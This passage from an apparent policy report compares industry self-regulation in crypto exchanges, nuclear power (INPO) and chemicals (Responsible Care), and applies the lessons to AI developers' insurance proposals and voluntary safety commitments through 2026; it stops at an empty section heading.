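The two methods give worryingly different estimates. The first-digit method misses fake trades whose sizes start with the normal mix of digits, so the draft treats its estimate as a lower bound. The round-size method assumes that honest trading programs are equally common on all exchanges. If unregulated exchanges attract more of them, this method will count some real trades as fake. The study checked this by testing the unrounded trades separately. On most unregulated exchanges, these trades broke the expected pattern for large trades. On half of the smaller unregulated exchanges, they also broke Benford's law, which trades by honest programs should follow.

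So the well-known figure of more than 70% could be quite inaccurate, although the three groups rank in the same order on every measure in the table. In a 2020 settlement, the Canadian exchange Coinsquare admitted to about 840,000 wash trades, worth around 590,000 bitcoins in total.

### Why it paid to fake volume

People choosing an exchange often start with a ranking website. The most popular one, CoinMarketCap, ranked exchanges almost entirely by the volume they reported. Cong and colleagues estimate that an exchange that faked 70% of its volume rose by more than 25 places in one calculation and 46 in another. At least 17 of the unregulated exchanges got over 30% of their web traffic from CoinMarketCap, so a higher rank could bring in many real customers.

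Cheating hurt the honest exchanges. Coinbase reported about $15 billion of trading in the study's sample, while Coinbene, an obscure unregulated exchange, reported about $51 billion. An exchange that refused to cheat looked small and fell further down the list as more exchanges cheated, which led to a race to the bottom.

The pressure to fake trading volume was strongest on newcomers. Unregulated exchanges less than five years old faked about 81% of their volume, compared with 48% for older ones. Exchanges with many visitors also faked less, perhaps because they had a reputation to lose. Some exchanges paid their customers to fake volume, as Fcoin did by rewarding them with its own tokens for trading more.

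Publicity helped somewhat. After the study first circulated in 2019, CoinMarketCap and a competitor, CoinGecko, changed their rankings to rely less on reported volume. Exchanges then had less to gain from inflating their volume, even if nobody caught and punished them individually. But the improvement depended on companies that the exchanges could influence. In 2020 Binance bought CoinMarketCap, which published the best-known ranking of Binance and its competitors.

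### Did the licence keep exchanges honest?

New York's licence may have stopped exchanges from faking trades. Licensed exchanges had to give the regulator the amount, date and precise time of each transaction, which makes wash trading easy to detect, and they faced severe penalties. Cong and colleagues find this explanation plausible but do not claim that the licence was the cause. Exchanges that already intended to behave well may have been the ones that applied, perhaps to show customers that they were honest, much as some companies list their shares on a strict stock exchange.

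The comparison also includes only three regulated exchanges, all at least five years old. Unregulated exchanges of that age faked less too. The study covered all 29 exchanges for less than four months, so it can't show whether an exchange changed its behavior after getting a licence. Unlike the other tests, the round-size estimate takes the regulated exchanges as its standard of honesty, so they can fail it only by differing from each other.

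A licence did not guarantee a clean history. Coinbase paid a fine in 2021 in a case that included wash trading several years earlier. There is therefore good evidence that exchanges with a New York licence had little fake volume in 2019, but weaker evidence that the licence was the reason. To test whether it was, a study would need to follow the same exchanges before and after a regulator began to supervise them.

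### FTX and the voluntary bodies

Sam Bankman-Fried opened FTX in 2019, and within three years it was among the largest crypto exchanges. He also controlled a trading firm, Alameda Research. FTX let Alameda borrow customers' deposits, which Alameda spent on trading, investments and loans to insiders. In November 2022 a news report raised doubts about Alameda's finances, and customers rushed to withdraw their money. FTX couldn't pay them and filed for bankruptcy on November 11 with about $8 billion of customers' money missing. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and he received a 25-year sentence.

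Three years before the collapse, Alameda had published its own report on fake trading volume, in which it scored other exchanges on how much of their trading was real. The report may well have been useful, since anyone with the trading data could check it. But somebody had to inspect FTX's accounts to find out that it had lent out its customers' deposits, because the loans didn't appear in trading data.

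The industry had no body to do this. In 2018 the founders of Gemini proposed a self-regulatory organization, the Virtual Commodity Association. Several exchanges joined its early discussions, but it never gained legal powers. The better-known Crypto Rating Council began in September 2019. Its founding members, as listed on Jim Hamilton's blog (2019), included Coinbase, Kraken, Circle and Bittrex, but not FTX.

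The Council scored tokens on how likely US law was to treat them as securities, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (likely). According to Skevington and Bacina, two lawyers who reviewed the first ratings, Bitcoin and Litecoin received a 1 and Ethereum a 2. The ratings helped members avoid the serious legal trouble an exchange can get into by listing unregistered securities, but a low score did not mean that a token was a good investment or that its issuer was honest.

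The SEC did not endorse the ratings. Members had not promised to follow them, and each still decided for itself what to list. The Council did not protect customers' deposits or claim to, so it would be unfair to blame it for failing to stop FTX. The large American platforms can more reasonably be criticized for organizing around their own legal risk while leaving each company to manage the risk to its customers' money.

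Crypto exchanges were less exposed to each other's failures than it seemed, which gave them less reason to police each other. FTX's collapse frightened customers everywhere and helped bring down several crypto lenders, but it also benefited competitors. Binance's chief executive had hastened the run on FTX by announcing that Binance would sell its holdings of FTX's token, and a few months later Binance had a larger share of the market.

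After the collapse, many platforms published "proof of reserves", which shows that they control a certain amount of crypto. This was an attempt at a race to the top, but such a proof is of little use unless the platform also shows how much it owes. A platform that held $5 billion of coins and owed its customers $8 billion could truthfully prove that it had the $5 billion. Mazars, an accounting firm that had prepared these reports for Binance and others, stopped doing so in December 2022.

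### Japan's supervised body

Japan had already tried a more demanding approach. In January 2018 hackers stole at least $530 million of the cryptocurrency NEM from Coincheck, an exchange in Tokyo. Japan had introduced licences for crypto exchanges the year before, but Coincheck was still operating without one while it waited for a decision. The theft was Japan's second huge crypto theft, after the one that bankrupted the exchange Mt. Gox in 2014.

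Japan's licensed exchanges formed the Japan Virtual Currency Exchange Association (JVCEA) in March 2018, and the association then asked the Financial Services Agency (FSA), the national regulator, for official recognition. Finance Magnates' *Japanese Self-Regulatory Crypto Association Seeks Official Recognition* describes a two-month examination of whether the association could manage its members properly. The FSA granted recognition on October 24, and the association's first rules took effect the same day, according to Baker McKenzie's *Japanese Financial Services Agency Accredits the Japan Virtual Currency Exchange Association* (2018). All 16 licensed exchanges were members.

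The association could set rules for protecting customers' assets and preventing money laundering, and it could inspect and punish members. A senior FSA official told reporters that experts could write rules for such a fast-moving industry sooner than bureaucrats could (Oman Observer's *Japan grants cryptocurrency industry self-regulatory status*, 2018). Since 2020, the FSA has been able to refuse a licence to an exchange that neither belongs to the association nor has equivalent rules of its own, so an exchange can't escape the association's standards by leaving.

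The JVCEA rule that cost its members the most required an exchange to assess each new token and submit the assessment to the association before listing it. Like the 60-day testing rule in the first section, it made every member wait while exchanges abroad were already earning fees from the same token. By early 2022 there was a long queue. Members complained, and that March the association published a "green list" of tokens that exchanges could add without a new review. A token generally qualified if at least three member exchanges already listed it and six months had passed since the first of them did so.

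The green list was a sensible way to avoid reviewing Bitcoin again for every exchange. It also reduced the advantage of listing a token first, because competitors could quickly copy the listing once the token had qualified. But popularity among members is an indirect measure of quality, since three exchanges could all make the same mistake about a token.

The Financial Times reported in 2022 that the FSA had sternly warned the association about delays in adopting rules against money laundering and about how its board made decisions. The warning weakened the argument that a private body would be faster. But by noticing the delays and objecting to them, the FSA did what a backstop is supposed to do.

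FTX's Japanese subsidiary provided a much harder test. On November 10, 2022, a day before the parent company filed for bankruptcy, the FSA ordered FTX Japan to suspend most of its business and keep its assets in the country. Japanese law required exchanges to hold customers' money and crypto separately from their own, and to keep nearly all of the crypto offline. FTX Japan still had its customers' assets, and in February 2023 it began letting customers withdraw them in full.

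Most customers of the main FTX exchange waited until 2025 for their first payments. The bankruptcy plan repaid most of them more than the dollar value of their accounts on the day of the filing, but crypto prices had risen sharply by then. A customer with one bitcoin in FTX Japan got a bitcoin back, while a customer with one bitcoin on the main exchange got roughly its dollar value near the bottom of the market.

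The law and the FSA deserve most of the credit for this. Bankman-Fried could have ignored a voluntary rule about separate accounts much more easily, and the JVCEA had no power to stop a foreign parent company from taking the money. The association's inspections may have helped, but we don't know what would have happened without them. Thefts also continued under supervision. In May 2024 hackers took about $300 million from DMM Bitcoin, another JVCEA member. Its corporate group replaced the coins, and the exchange later closed.

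### Korea's joint delisting of WEMIX

Korea's largest exchanges tried to regulate themselves with much less legal support. Five of them formed the Digital Asset eXchange Alliance (DAXA) in June 2022, a month after the collapse of TerraUSD and Luna, two linked cryptocurrencies from a Korean entrepreneur. Members voluntarily agreed to coordinate on matters such as which tokens to delist, but the alliance could not fine them.

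DAXA's first big test was WEMIX, a token issued by Wemade, a Korean game company. Investors had learned that more WEMIX tokens were in circulation than Wemade had planned for. On November 24, 2022, DAXA announced that its members would stop trading the token. According to Asia Business Daily's *‘Wemix’ Returns to Coinone... Virtual Asset Market in Turmoil*, DAXA gave as its reasons the excess supply, wrong information given to investors, errors in Wemade's explanations and the damage to trust.

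Wemade asked a Seoul court to block the decision and lost. Upbit, Bithumb, Coinone and Korbit all stopped trading WEMIX at 3 p.m. on December 8. The crypto news site Forkast put their combined share of Korean crypto trading at more than 95%. Each exchange had much less to lose because they acted together, and customers who wanted WEMIX couldn't move to a large Korean competitor.

But the delisting also meant that the first exchange to relist WEMIX could attract its traders. Coinone relisted the token in February 2023, about ten weeks after the delisting. WEMIX soon had the second-largest share of trading on Coinone, which became the world's busiest market for the token, with about 60% more WEMIX trading than the next exchange, Gate (Asia Business Daily's *Wemix Becomes Coinone's Star Performer... Second Highest Trading Volume Share After Relisting*). Critics said that DAXA had become ineffective.

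The other members could detect Coinone's relisting immediately, since an exchange can't list a token secretly, but they had no sanction for it. They could only complain or relist WEMIX too, and by 2025 Bithumb, Korbit and Gopax had relisted it. Upbit, the largest exchange, had not. Wemade may have fixed its disclosures in the meantime, so relisting the token wasn't necessarily reckless. But the members had decided together to delist it, while Coinone decided alone to bring it back and collected the trading fees. An agreement to delist is incomplete unless it also settles who can decide to relist, and when.

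On February 28, 2025, hackers stole about ₩9 billion (roughly $6 million) of WEMIX tokens, and the issuer waited four days to disclose the theft. The Korean news site Bloomingbit reports that DAXA marked the token as a concern, found the issuer's explanations inadequate and, in early May, decided to delist it a second time. No token in Korea had been delisted twice before.

Wemade went back to court, complaining that DAXA had not properly disclosed its reasons or its process. The court again refused to intervene. Asia Business Daily's *Wemade WEMIX Secondary Delisting Confirmed... Court Says "Delay in Hacking Disclosure Unconvincing"* reports that the judges found it hard to conclude that the exchanges had been wrong. Bithumb, Coinone, Korbit and Gopax all ended trading on June 2, 2025. The token's price had fallen by 22% on the day of the ruling. Three weeks later, Bloomingbit expected an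 appeal to the Seoul High Court, and the price was about 15% higher than a month earlier. Trading on foreign exchanges had evidently allowed the token to survive.

The second delisting shows that the alliance survived Coinone's decision and could still act together. It's weaker evidence that restraint lasts, because exchanges are tempted later, when one of them can again win the whole Korean market for a token by relisting it. Regulators were also watching the exchanges more closely than in 2022, because a Korean law protecting users of crypto platforms had taken effect in July 2024.

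The case also raises a competition problem. Oh-Hoon Kwon, a lawyer interviewed in Cha & Kwon's *WEMIX Delisted Again* (2025), asked whether DAXA had abused its members' dominant position. When exchanges that handle nearly all of a country's trading refuse to deal with a company, they may be protecting customers or organizing a boycott. The exchanges gave up trading fees in this case, which makes a boycott less likely. But a token's issuer still needs a fair hearing, and in Korea the issuer had to go to court to get one.

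### The United States in late 2026

The US still has no self-regulatory organization with FINRA's powers over ordinary crypto trading. Congress has been considering a partial answer, the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, which would divide supervision of crypto between the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of futures markets. NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) describes the bill as the first attempt at general rules for the American industry.

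The House passed its version of the Clarity Act in July 2025. On September 15, 2026, the Senate refused to take up the bill, after opposition from Democrats and a handful of Republicans (CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill*, 2026). The vote was 49 to 50. It was procedural, so the bill was still pending in late October, according to EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026). Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, accused the Democrats who voted no of rejecting protections for customers' funds, although the Senate never voted on those protections separately.

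The House version gives an industry body a limited role. Crypto brokers and dealers would have to join a registered futures association, and the only one is the National Futures Association, the futures industry's SRO. Exchanges would have to register with the CFTC, keep customers' assets with a qualified custodian, and list only tokens that are not easy to manipulate. But each exchange would make the first judgment about whether a token met that standard, and it would earn fees from any token it approved.

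An American platform deciding whether to list a doubtful token has less to fear from the federal government than it did in 2023, now that the SEC has dropped its lawsuit against Coinbase and the bill is stuck in the Senate. The SEC sued Coinbase in 2023 partly for letting customers trade tokens that the agency considered unregistered securities. When it dropped the case in February 2025, it said it would develop rules for the industry instead. There was a reasonable argument for this, since companies had complained for years that nobody would tell them which tokens were securities.

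## Nuclear plant operators and chemical makers

American nuclear operators could rarely profit from each other's failures the way Binance did when it gained market share after FTX collapsed. In the 1970s most of them were utilities with regional monopolies, so a household in Philadelphia couldn't switch to a utility in Ohio. In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and by the end of the year the operators had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants.

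In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Chemical makers responded mainly with Responsible Care, a code of conduct. In both the chemical and nuclear industries, one company's accident harmed the rest. But the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sent inspectors into every nuclear plant, while chemical companies mostly assessed their own compliance.

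### Inspections, grades and insurance

In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which draws on well over a hundred interviews, Rees describes appalling safety practices before Three Mile Island and credits INPO with much of the improvement afterward. The title refers to the operators' belief that the worst-run plant could determine the future of all the others.

An INPO inspection team has about 20 members, some on loan from other operators. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report*, which discusses INPO as a model for offshore drilling, describes inspections of five to six weeks at every site once every two years. The inspectors check equipment and watch people work, then present their findings to the company's top executives. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* attributes much of INPO's effectiveness to its contact with workers, managers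 and executives. INPO's first head was a retired nuclear navy admiral, and INPO adopted the navy's emphasis on finding and correcting one's own mistakes.

INPO grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5. It keeps the grades from the public but reveals them at a conference of the operators' chief executives. An executive whose plant gets a 5 has to face peers who know the grade and could lose a great deal if the plant has an accident. Secrecy may make staff more willing to talk to inspectors, but it also prevents a plant's neighbors from putting pressure on a company with a bad grade.

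INPO membership is voluntary in theory, but Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, argues that a plant outside it would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He also argues that operators founded INPO because a federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, made them insure each other. If an accident causes more damage than the plant's own liability insurance covers, every reactor owner has to contribute. This was probably a minor reason in 1979, because an owner's share was then at most $5 million per reactor, far less than losing permission to run a reactor would have cost.

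INPO had no legal authority over the utilities, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. It could embarrass chief executives in front of their colleagues, but some executives could ignore that for years.

### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric ran the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In January 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the plant's history in a letter to a committee of the company's board. The company's president, Austin (1988), later forwarded the letter to the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

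INPO inspectors saw clear evidence of decline in December 1984 and told the company's two top executives. The inspectors returned a year later, sooner than normal, and gave the plant a 5. In April 1986 Pate met the executives privately after operators had mishandled the rods that control the nuclear reaction. That October, INPO found some improvement and raised the grade to 4.

The government was also worried. The NRC fined the company $200,000 in June 1986 for violations caused by numerous operator errors, and its chairman met the chief executive that November. Neither body had yet persuaded the company to fix the problem.

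On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on shift. The reports came from General Electric engineers whom the utility had hired to make the operators more professional. The engineers had first complained to management, without success. The decisive information came from people who were in the control room on every shift, rather than from INPO, which had raised the plant's grade after its last inspection five months earlier.

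After the shutdown, the company blamed its operators and played down senior management's failings. It refused INPO's request to see the records of the company's internal investigation until Pate insisted. Witnesses described operators playing video games and having rubber-band fights, and said that on one occasion everyone in the control room was asleep. By then, INPO had lowered the plant's grade back to 5.

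In his letter, Pate called the situation "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and noted that nobody at headquarters appeared to have been held accountable. He also had INPO ask the company to share the letter with the NRC, the plant's co-owners and its insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by nuclear operators. On January 29, Austin told the NRC that senior management accepted full responsibility. He resigned five days later, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019), a watchdog group.

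The letter probably helped to remove the company's leaders, which the NRC's fine had not done. But it came more than three years after INPO's first warning and nine months after the shutdown. By then the plant was earning nothing, and the NRC's chairman had given the executives what a spokesman called his strongest "tongue-lashing" (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1987). *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) says that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC then ordered a shutdown. At Peach Bottom the shutdown came first, and INPO used its harshest measure against a company already under heavy pressure from the government.

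### Did INPO make reactors safer?

American reactors improved greatly after 1979. They produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and 88% in 2000. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from roughly seven per reactor per year in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. These figures measure reliability better than safety, and owners had their own financial reasons to keep reactors running. Serious accidents are too rare to provide a better measure of safety.

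Even with perfect data, it would be hard to tell how much of the improvement came from INPO. The government also added regulations and enforced them more strictly after Three Mile Island, as The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* recounts. No similar plants stayed out of INPO, so researchers can't compare members with non-members. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, says this problem generally makes such programs hard to evaluate in concentrated industries, where almost every company joins at the same time.

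GAO found no evidence that the NRC relied on INPO's evaluations instead of conducting its own, although the NRC sometimes skipped a safety notice because INPO had already sent a warning. A watchdog group compared INPO's secret reports with the NRC's public ones and found problems that the NRC had apparently neither investigated nor disclosed (Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*). If the group was right, INPO caught problems that the government missed, but its secrecy kept the public from learning about them.

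Rees himself gives the NRC part of the credit, calling it a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO very likely helped, since it paid much more attention to daily operations than the NRC did. But INPO worked alongside a powerful public regulator, so we can't tell from its record how it would have done alone.

### Responsible Care

Chemical companies also had good reason to worry about each other. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of people with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. According to King and Lenox, industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another.

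The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, launched Responsible Care in 1988 and made it a condition of membership. Its six codes contained over 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by phasing out a toxic solvent or by using less paper in its offices.

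Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so by the time King and Lenox wrote. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association was lenient partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can go in punishing each other.

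Outsiders had trouble checking even simple promises. The codes required companies to make their safety and environmental policies public, so in 1992 a consumer group called 192 members' facilities and asked nine questions about them. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, report that 58% responded, and only 17% of those answered every question. In 1996 the association introduced reviews by other companies, but these were not audits. When the group called again in 1998, only a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to provide the required information.

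### Why polluters joined

King and Lenox studied about 1,500 chemical companies with 3,606 plants, using emissions the plants reported to the government from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how toxic it was, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and its branch of the industry, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

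In 1990 the 130 member companies tended to be larger and better known than the others, which makes sense because they had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. But they also polluted more than the study predicted for plants like theirs. King and Lenox acknowledge that members may have looked worse partly because they reported their emissions more carefully.

A code without penalties can be especially attractive to a heavy polluter. Suppose joining costs any company 1 in fees and staff time, and cleaning up its plants would cost a heavy polluter 8. A clean company gains 2 from the association's good name, while the polluter gains 5 because it faces more lawsuits and protests. If nobody checks whether members clean up, joining leaves the clean company 1 better off and the polluter 4 better off. After an accident, the polluter can also cite its membership as evidence that it took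 safety seriously. A polluter might also join in good faith, since it has the most to learn from other members.

If the association forced members to clean up, the polluter would pay 9 to gain 5, so it would leave and go on polluting. A voluntary body therefore can't solve this problem with penalties alone. INPO could demand more because an operator that left might lose its insurance, whereas most chemical companies already did business outside the association.

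### Pollution and accidents

Members of Responsible Care did not clean up faster than other companies. After 1990, non-members' annual rate of emissions reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. When King and Lenox compared plants with others in the same branch of the industry, members improved more slowly, but the difference was only about a twentieth of the typical variation between companies each year. It was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for each company's fixed characteristics. This is fairly strong evidence that the program produced no large improvement, but weak evidence that it made members worse.

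Gamper-Rabindran and Finger dispute some of the methods. The test that controlled for fixed characteristics relied on the few companies that joined or left during the study. The figures on changes in production were unreliable because a plant whose output fell by 20% might report this as 0.8, 8 or 80.

In their own study, they had to separate the effect of joining from the kind of company that joins. For a plant whose company owned several, they used pressures on the company's other plants. For example, if local regulations force Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Responsible Care becomes cheaper for Dow to join, and its membership would also cover its Louisiana plant. But the New Jersey regulations don't directly reduce pollution in Louisiana. The method therefore estimates the program's effect from companies that had outside reasons to join. The estimate would be wrong if Dow also used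 what it learned in New Jersey to clean up the Louisiana plant.

The version published in 2013 covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and finds that membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the program. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so an increase of that size would cancel nearly four years of progress. An earlier draft with fewer plants found no significant reduction on average, and only some of its tests showed an increase in air pollution per employee, of 7–9%. The figure depends on the method, but neither version supports the claim that the program reduced pollution.

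*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) used a similar approach but found, by contrast, that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3%. Matching members with similar non-members instead gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even the smaller estimate implied savings of $180 million a year.

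An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and can kill its workers, while much of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. This may explain why the same code seems to have worked better at preventing accidents than at reducing pollution. A code without penalties can teach companies to do what already benefits them, but it gives them little reason to pay for other people's safety. The reduction in accidents may also have been temporary. Li and colleagues found no significant reduction among members from 1995 to 2010, either because the program had become less effective or because other companies had caught up.

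### Outside auditors

The industry replied to its critics by pointing to reforms. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative said a modernized management system had replaced the old codes. From 2005 every member had to hire an independent auditor. The first certificate was due by the end of 2007, and a new one was required every three years.

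The chemical industry's use of third-party certification was a natural experiment on the most common proposal for fixing self-regulation. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) studied 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents.

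These results can't rule out a small benefit. But the auditors certified management systems, so a company with good procedures could pass even if its emissions were high. By 2002 the association itself recognized that federal regulations had caught up with much of what the program required, which left less for auditors to improve. The studies of certification give little support for optimism about Responsible Care, though in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King mentions a federal report that credits his research with helping the program "achieve its promise". AI companies that hire auditors may have the same problem if the auditors check only whether the companies followed their own procedures.

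### Would one AI accident hurt every developer?

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage the reputation of the whole AI industry. If so, developers might have the same reason to police each other that nuclear operators had.

Whether one AI developer's accident hurts the others depends on the kind of accident. If a model deletes a hospital's records, the hospital can switch to a competitor, which profits from the accident. If someone uses a model to make a pathogen, the public may demand restrictions on every frontier developer, including the careful ones. Even then, a government might restrict only models without certain safeguards, which would help companies that already had them. Foreign developers might escape the new rules.

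Suppose a developer would gain $4 billion of new business from a competitor's ordinary product failure but lose $10 billion if the failure were a disaster. If the two are equally likely, the developer expects to lose $3 billion from a competitor's failure. If ordinary failures are nine times as likely as disasters, it expects to gain $2.6 billion. Developers could therefore have good reason to inspect each other for biological misuse risks but no reason to help prevent each other's everyday failures.

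AI companies also compete much more directly than nuclear operators did. King and Lenox list limited competition among the reasons for INPO's success. An operator that kept a reactor shut for repairs lost money, but it didn't lose its customers to another utility. An AI company might lose customers to a rival, so it has more to gain from breaking a shared rule even if it fears a disaster just as much.

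Even if the nuclear analogy holds, fear of a shared disaster could lead AI companies to create something like the chemical industry's Responsible Care code just as easily as something like INPO. Bhopal hurt chemical companies that had nothing to do with it, yet the code they adopted did little about pollution. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect its members' reputation by changing how the public sees them, without fixing the underlying problem.

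### Insurance as a private regulator

Trout's proposal would give developers a financial stake in each other's safety instead of relying on their reputations. A law would require the major developers to insure against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, ideally through a single specialized mutual that they own together. A company could not satisfy the law by insuring itself through its own subsidiary.

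An insurer that has to pay for a disaster has a reason to prevent one. It can inspect a developer, charge more for dangerous practices, refuse coverage or fund safety research. Trout also thinks an insurer could correct for founders who sincerely underestimate the danger of their own models.

A mutual could also give developers a financial reason to prevent competitors' accidents. Suppose a competitor's accident would bring a developer $3 billion of new business, but the mutual would charge each member $5 billion toward the damages. The developer would lose $2 billion overall, so it would want the mutual to inspect its competitors strictly. If the charge were only $1 billion, the developer would still profit from the accident.

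The main difficulty is the size of the possible losses. If a company with $500 billion of assets has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $50 billion. The company can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $5 billion. This gap is a standard argument for compulsory insurance. But an insurer that covers at most $20 billion has an expected loss of $0.2 billion, so it has even less reason than the company to prevent the disaster. The pool that American reactor owners share for the worst nuclear accidents is about $16 billion. Insurance on that scale would help mainly if the insurer judged the risk more accurately than the company did.

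That would be hard with so little experience of AI catastrophes. Trout acknowledges that insurers in other industries have sometimes charged too little in order to win customers, or have encouraged them to hide information and treat safety as a box-checking exercise. A single mutual wouldn't have to compete on price, but the companies it inspected would own it, and they might prefer low premiums and lenient inspectors. Trout discloses that he works for a company that insures AI, and says it did not fund the research.

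Peach Bottom gives another reason for caution. In November 1984, at the request of its insurer, NEIL, Philadelphia Electric told INPO to send NEIL its evaluations, so the insurer had access to warnings more than two years before the shutdown. NEIL may have acted privately, but Pate's detailed chronology doesn't mention any action by the insurer before the government closed the plant.

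## AI companies' voluntary safety commitments, 2023 to 2026

AI developers began by making promises to governments, with no inspectors or shared insurer to enforce them. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple became the sixteenth in 2024. The companies promised to test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks and guard their model weights, the trained parameters that a thief could copy and run. They also promised to reward outsiders who found flaws, help people recognize AI-generated content and report publicly on what their models could do. Finally, they agreed to research risks to society and work on problems like climate change.

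Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the first seven companies made their commitments only for models more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model then on the market. A company slightly behind the frontier could therefore release a new model that the pledges did not cover. Nobody was responsible for checking compliance, and there was no penalty for a breach.

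In May 2024, 16 companies from several countries signed a second set of promises at a summit in Seoul, and four more signed later. Each of the 16 agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, specifying which risks it would consider intolerable. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep risks below its own limits. Keeping this promise could be very expensive, unlike keeping most of the White House pledges, but each company chose its own limits and judged whether it had reached them.

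Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum lets members compare testing methods, and in 2025 they agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. It can't inspect or fine members or delay their releases. xAI has not joined and has not obviously lost customers or investors by staying out, so the Forum lacks full coverage of the industry and its members have little to lose by leaving.

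### What the company frameworks promise

Most safety frameworks consist of if-then rules. The company names a dangerous ability, tests its models for it and lists the protections required once a model has it. Anthropic's 2025 policy, for example, had a threshold for models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make and use a biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI promised not to deploy models above its "High" threshold "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized".

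In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, compared the twelve frameworks public at the time. All twelve described safeguards for deployment. Nine set conditions for halting a deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. The wording also varied a lot. Meta wrote "we will stop development" if a model reached its critical threshold and Meta couldn't reduce the risk, while xAI listed thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". Twenty companies had signed the Seoul commitments by then, so eight had not published a framework ten months after the deadline.

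The frameworks are no longer purely voluntary in California. Since January 2026 a state law, Senate Bill 53, has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer can still rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore makes it riskier to break a promise quietly than to weaken it openly. It may also discourage companies from making precise promises, because vague ones are harder to violate.

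### Scores on the White House pledges

Wang and her coauthors, from Brown, Harvard and Stanford, divided the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a program to detect insider threats. A company got a point only if they found sufficient evidence in what the company itself had published by the end of 2024.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17%. Eleven companies scored zero in this area, and only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned any points.

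A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. The companies had not promised to publish evidence, except under the pledge on public reporting, and a detailed description of their security could help someone steal model weights. Some signatories also do little model development, so they have few weights to protect. A high score doesn't prove that the pledges had an effect either, because a company may have been doing the same things before it signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report after six months on what they did for each pledge, which would help show whether the pledges changed anything.

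The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores. The Forum may help its members keep their promises, but the companies that joined may also have already differed from the others, as with foreign companies that list their shares in New York. All six were among the first seven companies to sign, and they include some of the richest and most closely watched developers.

### Late and missing safety reports

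The pledge to report publicly on new models is the easiest to check, because anyone can see whether a report exists. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called experimental, and published a short safety document about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its safety document in August. xAI had also missed its own May deadline for a final safety framework.

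The late reports appeared a few weeks after people had started using the models, so outsiders couldn't use them to object before release. Google and OpenAI also used their own labels to explain why the usual report wasn't due yet, or at all. In August 2025 sixty British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them, and no outside body had the authority to settle the question.

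### The Summer 2026 index

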